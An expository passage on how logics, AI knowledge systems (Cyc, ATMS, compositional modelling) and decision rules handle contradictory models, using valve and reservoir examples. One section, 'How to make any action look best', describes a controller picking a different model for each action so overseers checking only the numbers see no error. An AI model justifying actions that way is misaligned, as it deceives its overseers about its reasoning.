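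| **neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **false** | true | both | neither | false |

An inference is valid if the conclusion is at least true (true or both true and false) whenever all the premises are. Disjunctive syllogism, which infers q from "p or q" and "not p", fails this test when p is both true and false and q is only false.

1. "p or q" is both. The evidence for p supports it, and there is evidence against each part.
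2. "Not-p" is both, because p is.
3. q is false.

When p is both true and false and q is only false, the premises "p or q" and "not-p" are at least true, but the conclusion q is not. Explosion fails under the same values, because p and "not-p" are at least true while q is only false.

Unlike Jaśkowski, Belnap keeps adjunction. If one model gives 5 bar, the other gives 40 grains and nothing contradicts either figure, the computer can combine them. But it then has trouble applying the rule that such a setting is acceptable. Classical logic treats "if A, then B" as "not-A or B", and getting from that and A to B takes disjunctive syllogism, which Belnap's logic does not allow. Relevant logics, which require a real connection between premises and conclusion, have a separate "if" that works even when the premises are inconsistent. An engineer would need to use such a conditional or write the rule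 as an instruction to the program instead of storing it as a sentence.

The tables also give odd results when informants disagree about whether a pump is running and nobody has mentioned the tank. "The pump is running and the tank is full" is then false, while "the pump is running or the tank is full" is true, so neither value shows the disagreement. Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, objects that this makes little sense if "neither" means "not known yet", because a report about the tank could still arrive. In Basu's logics, which add a fifth value for what nobody can ever know, both sentences are "not known yet". The drawback is that p no longer implies "p or q", the inference in line 3 of the proof of explosion.

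A more serious limitation for an agent is that Belnap's values do not count or weigh informants. Jakl describes an ordering of the values by amount of information, with "neither" at the bottom and "both" at the top. As long as the computer only adds reports, a sentence can move up this ordering but never down. Once a sentence is "both", further reports do not change its value, even if a thousand informants affirm it and only one denies it.

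### What every consistent part implies

In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor took a different approach, which keeps classical logic but applies it only to consistent parts of the premises. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent selection of premises to which nobody could add another premise without creating a contradiction. Take these five premises, where the arrow means "if … then":

p, not-p, p → r, not-p → r, q

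There are two maximal consistent subsets:

1. p, p → r, not-p → r, q
2. not-p, p → r, not-p → r, q

A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from both subsets, which Meheus calls strong consequence. The reasoner accepts q, which both subsets contain, and r, which follows from p in one subset and from not-p in the other. Neither p nor not-p follows from both, so the reasoner leaves p undecided.

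This result is attractive, but it depends on how the premises are written. If the store contains "p and q" as one sentence instead of two, the subset with not-p must leave out the whole sentence, and the reasoner loses q. The number of subsets also grows quickly. Twenty unrelated contradictions of this simple kind give 2²⁰ subsets, more than a million.

The valve agent would lose more than q. If the pressure figure depends on the premise that the liquid has no gaps, and the leakage figure depends on the opposite premise, then each figure follows only from the subsets that contain its premise, and the agent can derive neither by strong consequence.

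### Conclusions reached by incompatible routes

The reasoner above can safely accept r. The two conditionals belong to both subsets, and together they imply r because p and not-p cannot both be false. This guarantee is often missing for two conflicting models, since both may be false. When arguments from conflicting models reach the same conclusion, logicians call it a floating conclusion.

Horty (2002) argues in *Skepticism and floating conclusions* that a careful reasoner may refuse to accept such conclusions. In his example, you want to put a large deposit on a yacht but can pay the balance only if you inherit half a million dollars. Both your parents are dying, and each has that amount. Your extremely reliable brother writes that your father is leaving everything to him but your mother is leaving her money to you. Your equally reliable sister writes that your mother's money will go to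 her and your father's to you. Both letters imply that you will inherit half a million dollars, but they contradict each other about which parent will leave it to you.

Most people Horty has told about the case distrust the conclusion, though he has not done a formal survey. At least one letter is wrong, so both may be, in which case you will inherit nothing. Accepting the floating conclusion requires the further assumption that one of the letters is right, which does not follow from any rule of logic.

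Whether the second letter should worry you depends on how the letters could be wrong. Suppose you are at first equally likely to inherit from your father only, your mother only, both or neither. Each sibling names the right possibility 99 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. After your brother's letter alone, the chance that you will inherit nothing is 0.33 percent. If your siblings make mistakes independently, your sister's letter lowers it to 0.17 percent, because both of them would have to be wrong for you to inherit nothing.

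If there is also a 1 percent chance that your parents misled everyone, which would make both letters guesswork, the risk of inheriting nothing is about 0.6 percent after one letter and 7 percent after two that conflict. Guesswork produces conflicting letters far more often than reliable reporting does, so the conflict is evidence that both letters are unreliable. An agent should have the same worry about two models fitted to the same faulty data.

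Prakken (2002), in *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, defends floating conclusions against Horty. He argues that the yacht case contains an unstated assumption that conflicting reports like these discredit their sources. With that assumption made explicit, neither letter supports anything, so there is no floating conclusion to reject. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, find this defence incomplete because it does not explain why such assumptions belong in some examples and not others.

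They suggest accepting floating conclusions by default, with two main exceptions. The first is when the conflict discredits the sources, as in the yacht case. The second is when a compromise between the conflicting views is likely and the conclusion does not follow from it. If Mary works in Vancouver and her husband lives in Toronto, she probably lives in one of those cities. But if Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her husband works in Alexandria, Virginia, they may well live between the two, in Washington. In a similar example from Horty, half of a group of economists predict a downturn caused by rising inflation and half predict one caused by deflation, but prices might stay steady and the economy healthy.

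Schuster and colleagues base the proposal on their own and other people's intuitions, mostly those of academics. The proposal seems reasonable for everyday cases, but the default is risky for an agent working outside its models' tested ranges, where both models could easily be wrong. Such an agent should look for a third possibility before it counts the models' agreement as support.

How much support a conclusion needs also depends on the stakes. Horty considers the objection that if the deposit were only a dollar, many people would pay it because of the two letters. He replies that taking this seriously would mean ranking conclusions by how firmly the premises support them, whereas a logic traditionally only separates conclusions that follow from those that don't.

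### Classical rules until a contradiction turns up

In Belnap's logic, a detective who knows that either the butler or the gardener is guilty, and then clears the butler, still can't conclude that the gardener is guilty, even when the evidence about the butler is consistent. Diderik Batens designed the first adaptive logic around 1980 to deal with this kind of problem.

Meheus explains that an adaptive logic for handling inconsistency combines two sets of rules. The rules of a paraconsistent logic always apply, while the remaining rules of classical logic apply only on a condition, which the reasoner writes beside the line of the proof where the rule is used.

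1. The butler or the gardener did it.
2. The butler did not do it.
3. The gardener did it. (Condition: the evidence about the butler is consistent.)
4. The butler did it.

Line 4 might come from a new witness or from a closer reading of files the detective already had. Either way, it breaks the condition, so the detective marks line 3 and stops using it. The detective can still use disjunctive syllogism for everything else in the case.

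Meheus finds the same pattern in the work of Rudolf Clausius, a founder of thermodynamics. Around 1850 Clausius was working with two incompatible accounts of heat. One treated it as a substance that cannot be created or destroyed, and the other as something that can turn into work. He wanted to prove Carnot's theorem, which states that no engine is more efficient than a reversible one. In each of two proofs, he assumed the theorem was false and derived a contradiction. He rejected one proof, Meheus argues, because its contradiction followed from the two accounts of heat alone and so gave no reason to reject the assumption. In the proof he kept, the contradiction arose only when he added the assumption. Meheus claims only that Clausius had good logical instincts, not that he knew he was using an unusual logic.

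Meheus reports that in almost all adaptive logics, the order in which the reasoner draws inferences does not affect which conclusions finally stand. This is a clear advantage over admitting sentences one at a time whenever they pass a consistency check, where the order could decide whether an agent considered a valve setting safe. But generally no procedure is guaranteed to confirm that a conclusion will stand, even when it will, so an agent with a deadline has to act on conclusions it might have to withdraw later.

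The reasoner also needs a strategy for when the premises do not show which statement is contradictory. Suppose a plant's log records that pump A or pump B failed, but according to maintenance reports neither did. At least one of these denials must conflict with the log, and nothing shows which. The log also records that pump A failed or the alarm is faulty, and that pump B failed or the alarm is faulty. The Minimal Abnormality strategy allows only situations with as few contradictions as possible, so a reasoner using it assumes that just one pump failed. Whichever pump that was, the other did not fail, so the alarm must be faulty. This is a floating conclusion, and it is wrong if both pumps failed and the alarm works. Horty's objection therefore applies to some adaptive logics too.

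### Probabilities that record conflict

Unlike Belnap's four values, probabilities can distinguish a lone dissenter from an evenly divided group, but some ways of combining evidence hide the conflict. Dempster–Shafer theory assigns weights to sets of hypotheses, and *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026) notes that the theory's standard rule of combination normalises conflicting weight away. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives meningitis a weight of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, while another gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. Their diagnoses overlap only on the tumour, whose weights multiply to 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and scales the remainder up to 1, so the tumour becomes certain even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

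Klein and colleagues instead keep conflict as a separate quantity. They give each sentence four numbers that add up to 1, one each for belief, disbelief, uncertainty and conflict. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) extends this to six numbers by also recording which evidence is reliable.

Their system gives each state in a set a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A state may support a sentence A, its negation, both or neither. In some states the evidence about A is also reliable, and such a state must support either A or its negation, but not both. This gives six kinds of state, shown here with invented weights for A = "the pipe's seal will hold".

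| Kind of state | Supports A | Supports not-A | Reliable | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable belief | yes | no | yes | 20% |
| Belief | yes | no | no | 30% |
| Conflict | yes | yes | no | 15% |
| Disbelief | no | yes | no | 10% |
| Reliable disbelief | no | yes | yes | 5% |
| Uncertainty | no | no | no | 20% |

The probability of a sentence, p, is the total weight of the states that support it. Here p(A) is 20 + 30 + 15 = 65 percent and p(not-A) is 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 percent. These need not add up to 100, because some states support both sentences and others support neither. Four axioms define the probabilities:

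1. A sentence that the logic proves without premises has probability 1.
2. A sentence that implies everything has probability 0.
3. If A implies B, then p(A) is no greater than p(B).
4. p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B).

When B is not-A, the fourth axiom gives 65 + 30 = 15 + 80. The longer list is useful because 65 and 30 alone would also fit evidence with no conflict and 5 percent uncertainty.

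Evidence for A can also increase the conflict between A and not-A. Suppose the agent learns only that p(A) should rise from 65 to 80 percent. It multiplies the weight of every state that supports A by 80/65 and the weight of every other state by 20/35. The conflict rises from 15 to about 18 percent, because the conflicting states also support A. Support for not-A falls only from 30 to about 27 percent, whereas an ordinary probability for not-A would have to be 20 percent.

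Borja Macías and colleagues use "reliable" for evidence that the agent treats as conclusive and is unwilling to reconsider. If the agent accepts that the evidence about A is reliable, then A and not-A together imply everything again. For example, if an engineer marked the evidence about gaps in the liquid as reliable and stored both models' contradictory claims about them, the agent could derive any statement from those claims.

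The 65 percent is a weight of evidence, and it also should not be read as the chance that the seal will hold. In an example from Borja Macías and colleagues, the states are the residents of a country and the sentence is about belief in God. The probability is then the share of residents who have reasons to believe, not the probability that God exists. To treat the weight of evidence as a chance, an agent would need a record of how often evidence of that kind has turned out to be right.

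### Tolerating contradictions without believing them

None of these methods requires believing that a contradiction is true. When Belnap's computer gives a sentence the value "both", it has received conflicting reports, and at least one informant may be wrong. Dialetheism is the much stronger view that some contradictions are true. Its best-known defender, Graham Priest, uses a logic in which a sentence can actually be both true and false. The usual candidates for true contradictions are paradoxes such as "this sentence is false", which seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true.

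The distinction affects what an agent should do next. If a contradiction comes from an error, the agent has a reason to look for the error, perhaps by asking another informant or measuring again. If the contradiction is true, there may be no error to find. Physicists have no reason to think that a liquid both has gaps and lacks them, as a true contradiction between its two models would require. They have a good explanation of why matter made of particles can look continuous on a large scale.

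### What a proof of non-triviality leaves open

A logician can prove that a contradiction does not imply everything by finding one case in which the contradictory premises hold and some other sentence does not. In Belnap's logic, one such case makes p both true and false, and q only false. This guarantee holds for any subject and any number of premises, but it covers only what follows from the stored information, which may be wrong.

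Suppose one of the agent's models predicts a pressure of 5 bar in a pipe, the other predicts 7, and the pipe can safely take 6. In Jaśkowski's logic, the agent may hold both "the pipe is safe" and "the pipe is not safe", but may not combine them into a single statement. In Belnap's logic, "the pipe is safe" has the value "both", meaning both true and false. Under Rescher and Manor's cautious approach, the agent accepts neither sentence, and in an adaptive logic it withdraws any inference that assumed the evidence about the pipe was consistent. The agent can still reason about the pump's power supply despite the contradiction. But it must also decide whether to open the valve, and none of these logics has a rule for choosing which prediction to use.

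## Computer systems built to hold contradictory theories

The premises used in the logics above include no information about where each model is reliable. In several AI projects of the 1980s and 1990s, researchers added this information by hand, labelling each statement or model with its assumptions. Their programs used the labels to select which statements or models to combine.

### Cyc: from one store of facts to hundreds

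Cyc is a project begun in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge in a form a computer can reason with. Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that the team had spent a person-century on it and entered about a million statements by hand, including that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts.

That statement is false during heart surgery, and half of it is false in the dark. At first the Cyc team tried to strip statements of their context and keep them all in one large pool. Lenat (1998) recalls in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* that this became harder as Cyc grew. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, the team divided it into hundreds of contexts, usually called microtheories.

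Each microtheory should be consistent, but two microtheories may contradict each other. One may assume adequate light and contain the statement about noses, while another assumes total darkness and contains "You cannot see anything." Microtheories also inherit statements from more general ones. A microtheory about weddings can include everything in a general microtheory about events without anyone re-entering it. A microtheory that inherited from both the light and the darkness microtheories would contain a contradiction, so somebody has to choose what each one inherits.

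### Moving a statement between contexts

The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed writing ist(c, p) for "p is true in context c". The statements ist(daylight, you can see noses) and ist(darkness, you cannot see anything) can both be true, just as a character can be dead in one film and alive in another.

Nayak's *Representing Multiple Theories* describes a NASA program for modelling the atmosphere of Saturn's moon Titan. Scientists can treat the gases there as non-ideal or as ideal, which means ignoring the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. These treatments contradict each other, so each gets its own context. Nayak's logic requires every context to be consistent but doesn't require it to be true, because useful theories are often only approximations.

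A program needs rules for moving statements from one context to another, which researchers call lifting. There are three main kinds:

1. **Copy the statement.** If ist(c₁, p), then ist(c₂, p). This is safe when everything c₁ assumes also holds in c₂.
2. **Restore what the first context left out.** In a context about one particular moment t, "McCarthy is at Stanford" needs no date. Elsewhere it becomes "McCarthy is at Stanford at time t".
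3. **Add the assumption as a condition.** If c₁ assumes s and c₂ does not, then ist(c₁, p) gives ist(c₂, if s then p).

Copying the statement about noses into the darkness context unchanged would create a contradiction. The third rule changes it to "if there is enough light, you can see people's noses", which causes no contradiction because there is no light in that context.

It is also useless there, and the valve agent could have the same problem. Suppose its continuous model predicts a pressure of 5 bar, and the agent lifts this figure into the particle model's context with the condition "if the liquid has no gaps". The agent then learns nothing about the pressure, because the liquid does have gaps in that context. The condition has to be one that both models can accept, such as "if the average density varies smoothly". Lenat recognises that a statement relies on only some of its context's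 assumptions, but somebody still has to work out which ones.

Lenat admits that this first version of contexts fell short. Lifting took so much computation that the team allowed only trivial cases of it. Careful labelling therefore brought little immediate benefit, so people wrote down very few of the assumptions. They also had trouble deciding which context a new statement belonged in. Cyc could hold "if P, then Q" in one context and P in another and still fail to conclude Q in a third, because one or both statements could not be lifted there. By 1998 Cyc had thousands of contexts, and Lenat proposed describing each by its position along twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture and level of detail.

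Dividing a store into contexts can also greatly reduce computation. A program that checks 200 yes-or-no statements for consistency by trying every combination has 2²⁰⁰ combinations to try. If the statements are split into twenty separate contexts of ten, each context has 2¹⁰ combinations, for a total of about 20,000. Nayak proves a more general result of this kind for when the rules linking the contexts have a restricted form.

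### Copeland's objection to Cyc

Copeland's 1997 critique, *CYC*, describes how Cyc handles a contradiction. Cyc first traces the two conflicting statements back to their premises and tries to reject one, using notes from the people who entered the premises about which are least reliable. If that fails, it compares the two lines of reasoning and chooses, for example, the one with fewer steps.

Copeland thinks this preference for short arguments is poorly justified, since being short doesn't make an argument's conclusion more likely to be true. Explosion, for instance, takes only two steps to derive any conclusion from a pair of contradictory premises.

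When neither method settles the matter, Copeland sees three options. Cyc can stop and wait for a person, set aside every statement involved (possibly a large part of its knowledge base), or carry on and risk the damage spreading. Lenat and his colleague Edward Feigenbaum seemed to favour carrying on. They compared the knowledge base to "a set of independently supported buttes", where a tremor in one would leave the rest standing. Copeland replies that Cyc is a single system in which results from one part are available to all the others. Within the affected area it "will answer Yes to anything", and Copeland asks readers to imagine such a program controlling missiles.

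Microtheories partly answer this objection. If results leave a microtheory only by inheritance or lifting, a contradiction can spread only along those routes. A contradiction about weddings would then affect little else, but one in a general microtheory about time would reach every microtheory that inherits from it. Cyc's builders allowed little lifting, which limited the spread of contradictions but also blocked useful conclusions. Copeland's objection still holds within a single microtheory, where two contradictory statements can do as much harm as in one large pool.

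### Graphs of models: using an error to choose the next model

Cyc's contexts keep contradictory theories apart but don't determine when a program should switch between them. Addanki, Cremonini and Penberthy (1989), in *Reasoning About Assumptions in Graphs of Models*, designed a method for switching that uses a graph in which each node is a model and each edge is labelled with the assumptions that change between the two models it joins.

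A closed tank holds carbon dioxide at 27°C, with one mole of gas per litre. The ideal gas model assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract each other. Dropping either assumption or both gives three more models, for a total of four. Here R is the gas constant, T the temperature, v the volume per mole, b the room the molecules take up, and a the strength of their attraction.

| Model | Formula for pressure | Prediction |
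|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas | RT/v | 24.9 bar |
| Molecules take up room | RT/(v − b) | 26.1 bar |
| Molecules attract | RT/v − a/v² | 21.3 bar |
| Both (van der Waals) | RT/(v − b) − a/v² | 22.4 bar |

Suppose the gauge reads 22.0 bar and the user will accept an error of up to 0.5 bar.

1. The program starts with the simplest model, the ideal gas, whose prediction is 2.9 bar too high.
2. It looks for an edge that lowers the pressure. Giving the molecules room would raise it, but letting them attract each other lowers it, so the program switches to the third model.
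3. The new prediction, 21.3 bar, is 0.7 bar too low.
4. The program now needs an edge that raises the pressure. It gives the molecules room as well, gets 22.4 bar, and stops.

Addanki and colleagues point out that errors contain information about how the values need to change. The program therefore doesn't have to try every model. They built versions of it for mechanics, thermodynamics and fluid dynamics.

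Nayak (1992) explains in *Automated Modeling of Physical Systems* that a program can sometimes find an error in a model without an experiment, by checking the model's predictions against its assumptions. If a model assumes that a wire stays cool but predicts that it will glow, the program can reject the model.

In the original method, people had to write rules for each field about how dropping an assumption changes the predictions. Weld (1990), in *Approximation Reformulations*, found a general method for cases where the detailed model approaches the simple one in a limit, as a model with friction approaches a frictionless one when friction shrinks to zero. The program works out whether a prediction rises or falls as the model moves away from that limit. For the tank, calculus shows that pressure falls as a increases and rises as b increases, so nobody has to write the rule. But the result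 is certain only close enough to the limit, and Weld's theorem doesn't establish how close that is.

Weld (1992), in *Automatic Selection of Bounding Abstractions*, also uses the direction of an error to answer safety questions with little computation. If a simple model always overestimates pressure, and its estimate is below the tank's limit, the detailed model's estimate must be below that limit too. As an example, Weld labels the edge between the ideal gas and van der Waals models with the information that the ideal gas law overestimates pressure.

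Relying on Weld's label works for carbon dioxide in a tank that can take 25 bar, where the ideal gas estimate is 24.9 bar and the van der Waals figure is lower. But helium molecules attract each other so weakly that their size affects the pressure more than their attraction does. For helium in the same tank, the ideal gas estimate is also 24.9 bar, but the van der Waals figure is 25.5 bar. A program that relied on the label would pass the tank as safe. Somebody would therefore need to record the range over which the label has been tested.

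### Compositional modelling: building a model for each question

A graph of models needs a separate node for every model, which soon becomes impractical. If a machine has 30 parts and each part can be modelled in two ways, there are about a billion models of the whole machine. Falkenhainer and Forbus (1991), in *Compositional modeling*, store small pieces called model fragments and let a program assemble them to suit each question. Each fragment has four parts:

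- **Objects:** the arrangement it applies to, such as two containers joined by a pipe.
- **Assumptions:** the simplifications it makes, such as flow without friction.
- **Operating conditions:** the range of values in which it holds.
- **Relations:** the equations it contributes if the other three parts are satisfied.

The program may use contradictory fragments for different questions, but not for the same aspect of the same thing. To enforce this rule, Falkenhainer and Forbus put competing assumptions into groups, and the program has to choose exactly one from each group that matters to the question. In one group, the choices are that a fluid has no viscosity, ordinary viscosity, or the more complicated viscosity of toothpaste.

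Engineers use the Reynolds number, which is speed times pipe width divided by a measure of viscosity, to tell when flow in a pipe stops being smooth, usually at about 2,300. Water moving at 0.1 metres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 2,000, so a program can use the model fragment for smooth flow. At twice the speed, the number is about 4,000, and the formula for smooth flow would give only about 40 percent of the pressure lost to friction. The program detects that the fragment's operating condition no longer holds, replaces it with the fragment for turbulent flow, and builds a new model.

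Falkenhainer and Forbus tried this on a model of a ship's steam engine. Their program answered questions such as how the furnace's mix of fuel and air affects steam production, taking a few minutes for each on a computer of the time. In one answer, it explained that it had to assume turbulent flow because the Reynolds number was above 2,300.

Nayak built a similar program and tested it on ten devices, including an electric bell and a temperature gauge in which a current bends a metal strip by heating it. The program must treat the wire as having resistance to explain how the gauge works, because a perfect conductor would produce no heat. It can ignore the electricity when explaining how warm weather affects the gauge. The program found suitable models after searching a tiny fraction of the possible ones, though Nayak chose the devices mainly to show that the same component needs different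 models in different machines.

Falkenhainer and Forbus also allow different ontologies. One describes the liquid in each container as a whole, and another describes a small piece of liquid as it moves around the system. The program does not mix the two when it models the same process, but an analysis in one can use earlier results from the other. This is close to what the valve agent needs, provided somebody has decided which results are safe to reuse.

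### Truth maintenance: tracking what each conclusion depends on

Programs that switch assumptions often have to withdraw conclusions, and starting again each time would be wasteful. In 1986 the computer scientist Johan de Kleer published the assumption-based truth maintenance system, or ATMS. For each conclusion, it records the smallest sets of assumptions that support it. When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the program marks it as a "nogood" and rules out every larger set that contains it.

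Imagine a plant in which the program makes three assumptions:

- **A:** the flow in the pipe is smooth.
- **B:** the flow meter is accurate.
- **C:** the pressure gauge is accurate.

The program calculates a pressure of 5 bar from A and B. The gauge reads 7 bar, so C alone implies 7. The pressure can't be both, so {A, B, C} is a nogood. The program can still use any two of the assumptions together, and it keeps both figures, along with the assumptions each one depends on.

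Then the program calculates a Reynolds number of 4,000 from the flow meter's reading. If the meter is accurate, the flow is not smooth, so {A, B} is a nogood too. The program removes {A, B} wherever it appears as support.

| Conclusion | Support after the first clash | Support after the second |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure is 5 bar | {A, B} | none |
| The pressure is 7 bar | {C} | {C} |
| The pressure is above 4 bar | {A, B} or {C} | {C} |

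The program has withdrawn the 5 bar figure without recalculating anything else. Two largest sets remain, {A, C} and {B, C}, so either the meter is wrong or the flow is turbulent. An overseer can see that checking the meter would help settle which is true.

An overseer also can't conclude that the pressure is 7 bar just because both remaining sets include C. C remains only because neither C alone nor C with just one of the others has led to a contradiction. If the gauge is broken and nobody has entered evidence of that, the program will keep supporting a wrong figure.

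Downing and Shrager (1988), in *Assumption Management in Qualitative Medical Diagnosis*, applied an ATMS to medical diagnosis, which depends on many assumptions. They aimed to convert ideas such as "symptom" and "fault" into the ATMS's terms automatically, and found that they first had to spell out many implicit assumptions. The number of possible sets of assumptions doubles with each new assumption, though the program usually needs to store only a small fraction of these sets.

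### Querying inconsistent knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "Paris, capital of, France". The largest contain too many facts to check by hand, and they often combine sources that disagree. Researchers have developed ways to get sensible answers without first removing the contradictions, building on the basic method for databases that Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki set out in 1999.

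Like Rescher and Manor's maximal consistent subsets, the "repairs" in these methods are what is left after deleting just enough to restore consistency. Suppose a graph contains the facts that Ada was born in Lyon, that Ada was born in Nice, and that Ada works for a bank. A rule says that nobody has two birthplaces. There are two repairs, one without Lyon and one without Nice. A program can then accept an answer on any of three standards:

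- **Some repair supports it.** Ada was born in Lyon, and Ada was born in Nice. The program should treat these as possibilities and not combine them.
- **Every repair supports it.** Ada was born in France, since both cities are there, and works for a bank.
- **The facts common to all repairs support it.** Ada works for a bank. Her country of birth remains open.

The second standard accepts a floating conclusion, which Horty's example of the two letters gives some reason to distrust. The third avoids this and is often much faster, because the program can ignore every fact involved in a conflict, but it also loses more information. If the two sources disagree only about the city, "born in France" is a good answer, and the third standard discards it.

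Programs can do better if they have a ranking of which facts to prefer. Wikidata, a public knowledge graph with more than 100 million entries by 2025, lets its editors keep conflicting statements, attach a source to each, and rank them as preferred, normal or deprecated. An ordinary query returns only the statements with the best rank. This gives clear answers from inconsistent data, but people assign the ranks and can get them wrong.

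### Where the labels come from

Each of these systems needs someone to supply information that its models lack. Weld notes that many automated modelling programs take the hierarchy of models as given. Choueiry, Iwasaki and McIlraith (2004), in *Towards a practical theory of reformulation for reasoning about physical systems*, point out that work on selecting a model generally doesn't address where the alternatives come from, and that engineers often don't have several models to choose from.

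Falkenhainer and Forbus assume that the limits of each approximation are known in advance. This is reasonable for flow in pipes, which engineers have studied for more than a century. Without known limits, a program would have to estimate an approximation's error itself, and they warn that this can take as much work as using the more detailed model. Nayak leaves open how a program should choose a context and how it can tell that its current one is inadequate.

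Still, labels are valuable where people can write them. If the valve agent proposes a setting outside the operating conditions of every fragment it has, the program can stop and report that no model covers the case. That is much better than giving a confident figure from a model that nobody has tested under those conditions.

A neural network trained on a plant's records to predict pressure has no such labels. An engineer can get a rough idea of the network's tested range by comparing a new valve setting with those in the records, but this doesn't show which assumptions a particular prediction depends on. An ATMS could record only the assumption that the network is right, so one wrong prediction would count against everything the network predicts.

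## Choosing an action when the models disagree

Even when every model has a good label, two of them may cover the same decision and favour opposite actions. Logic can stop the contradiction from spreading, but the agent still has to choose an action.

In this invented example, a computer controls a reservoir above a town as a storm approaches. It can hold the stored water, release half or release all of it. Model A predicts that the storm will bring little water, in which case the town will need what is stored. Model B predicts a flood, which a full reservoir could not absorb. The payoffs combine the value of the water with the damage from any flooding, and we assume that everyone agrees on what the controller should achieve.

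| Action | Payoff if A is right | Payoff if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | −20 |
| Release half | 7 | 1 |
| Release all | 2 | 4 |

### How to make any action look best

A controller that may pick a different model for each action can justify any of the three actions. It can justify holding by using A for that action, which gives 10, more than either model gives for any other action. It can justify releasing half by using A for releasing half (7) and B for holding (−20), since releasing all earns at most 4. It can justify releasing all by using B for every action.

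Every number in these arguments comes from one of the models, so an overseer who checked only the numbers would find no mistake. The agent can avoid the mistake by scoring every action with both models and combining the scores by a rule. Somebody has to choose the rule in advance, because three reasonable rules can recommend three different actions here.

### Expected value, worst case and regret

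Give model A a weight w between 0 and 1, and give model B the rest. The expected payoffs are:

- hold: 10w − 20(1 − w) = 30w − 20
- release half: 7w + 1(1 − w) = 6w + 1
- release all: 2w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 2w

Holding is best if w is above 0.875, releasing half is best between 0.375 and 0.875, and releasing all is best below 0.375. The controller should therefore hold the water only if it gives A more than seven times the weight of B.

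The worst-case rule needs no weights. The lowest payoffs are −20 for holding, 1 for releasing half and 2 for releasing all, so the controller releases all. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2015) trace this rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, who treated a decision as a game against a hostile opponent. They object that the rule is extremely pessimistic regardless of the evidence. Even if the evidence justified giving A a weight of 0.999, the controller would empty the reservoir for an expected payoff of about 2, when holding would give almost 10.

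A worst-case controller can do better on average by randomising. If it releases half with probability 0.25 and all with probability 0.75, its average payoff is 3.25 under either model. But in any one storm, the town gets the result of a single random draw, not the average. Grand-Clément (2026) also points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that it is hard to explain to practitioners why a decision should depend partly on a random number generator.

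The third rule is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one available. If A is right, the regrets are 0 for holding, 3 for releasing half and 8 for releasing all. If B is right, they are 24, 3 and 0. Releasing half has the smallest maximum regret, 3, so an agent following this rule releases half.

A drawback of using regret is that adding an option nobody would take can change the choice. Suppose the controller could also open emergency gates, with a payoff of −10 under A and 15 under B. The best payoff under B is now 15, so the maximum regrets become 35 for holding, 14 for releasing half, 11 for releasing all and 20 for the gates. The controller now releases all, even though it has learned nothing new about the storm and leaves the gates shut.

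The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise between expected value and worst case, which scores each option by its lowest expected value over a range of probabilities. They wanted partly to explain why many people would rather bet on drawing red from an urn of 50 red and 50 blue balls than from an urn of 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mixture, even though they have no reason to think red is rarer in the second. If the reservoir controller can narrow w only to between 0.5 and 0.9, the scores are −5 for holding, 4 for releasing half and 2.2 for releasing all. Widening the range to 0 to 1 gives Wald's rule again.

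Releasing half seems the most sensible choice for this table unless somebody has good evidence for an extreme weight. It is best over half the possible values of w, and its worst payoff is only one point below that of releasing all.

### The value of testing first

The controller may be able to find out which model is right before it acts, for instance by measuring the water in the rivers upstream. Suppose w is 0.5. Without a test, its best action is to release half, which has an expected payoff of 4. A conclusive test would let it hold if A is right and release all if B is right, which raises the expected payoff to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The test is therefore worth doing if running it, including any delay, lowers the payoff by less than 3.

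The test is worth 3 for every w between 0.375 and 0.875, because releasing half falls 3 short of the best action under either model and the test removes this shortfall. The controller can therefore value the test without knowing w precisely.

Unreliable tests are worth much less. When w is 0.5, a test that is right 90 percent of the time is worth 1.4, and one that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 0.7. A test that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because the controller would release half regardless of the result.

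These figures assume that one of the models is right. If the measured flow matches neither prediction, the test has shown that the table is unreliable. That finding is useful, but the agent can't calculate its value from the table.

### What a weight means when both models are false

If the controller knows that both models are false, w needs some meaning other than the probability that A is true. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, write that in practice such weights come from expert judgement, from estimates based on data, or from treating all the models as equally likely. None of these methods establishes what w measures when every model is wrong.

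The weight could measure how often a model has succeeded on this kind of decision. The controller's engineers could look at similar past storms and count how often A's predicted payoffs were closer to what happened. A weight of 0.8 would then mean that relying on A would have been the better choice in about 80 percent of those storms. This frequency doesn't require either model to be true, but it does require enough similar storms.

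Such a weight applies to a particular question. Watson and Holmes give the example of a statistician who fits a bell curve to data that really follow an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. The error may hardly matter for estimating the average, but it can matter a great deal for estimating the chance that a value falls in a given interval. Suppose daily inflow follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. A bell curve with the same average and spread puts the chance of an inflow above 4 at about 0.13 percent, but the true chance is 1.8 percent. A town could safely use the bell curve to plan its yearly supply, but it would underestimate the chance of such large inflows by a factor of about fourteen.

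Even with sensible weights, the expected payoff is an average of numbers that may all be wrong. If neither model includes a weak embankment, holding the water could turn out far worse than −20.

### How updating can discard the model the agent needs

When a controller updates its model weights by Bayes's rule, the many easy days can affect those weights more than the few days that matter, as in the earlier example of gentle and violent flows.

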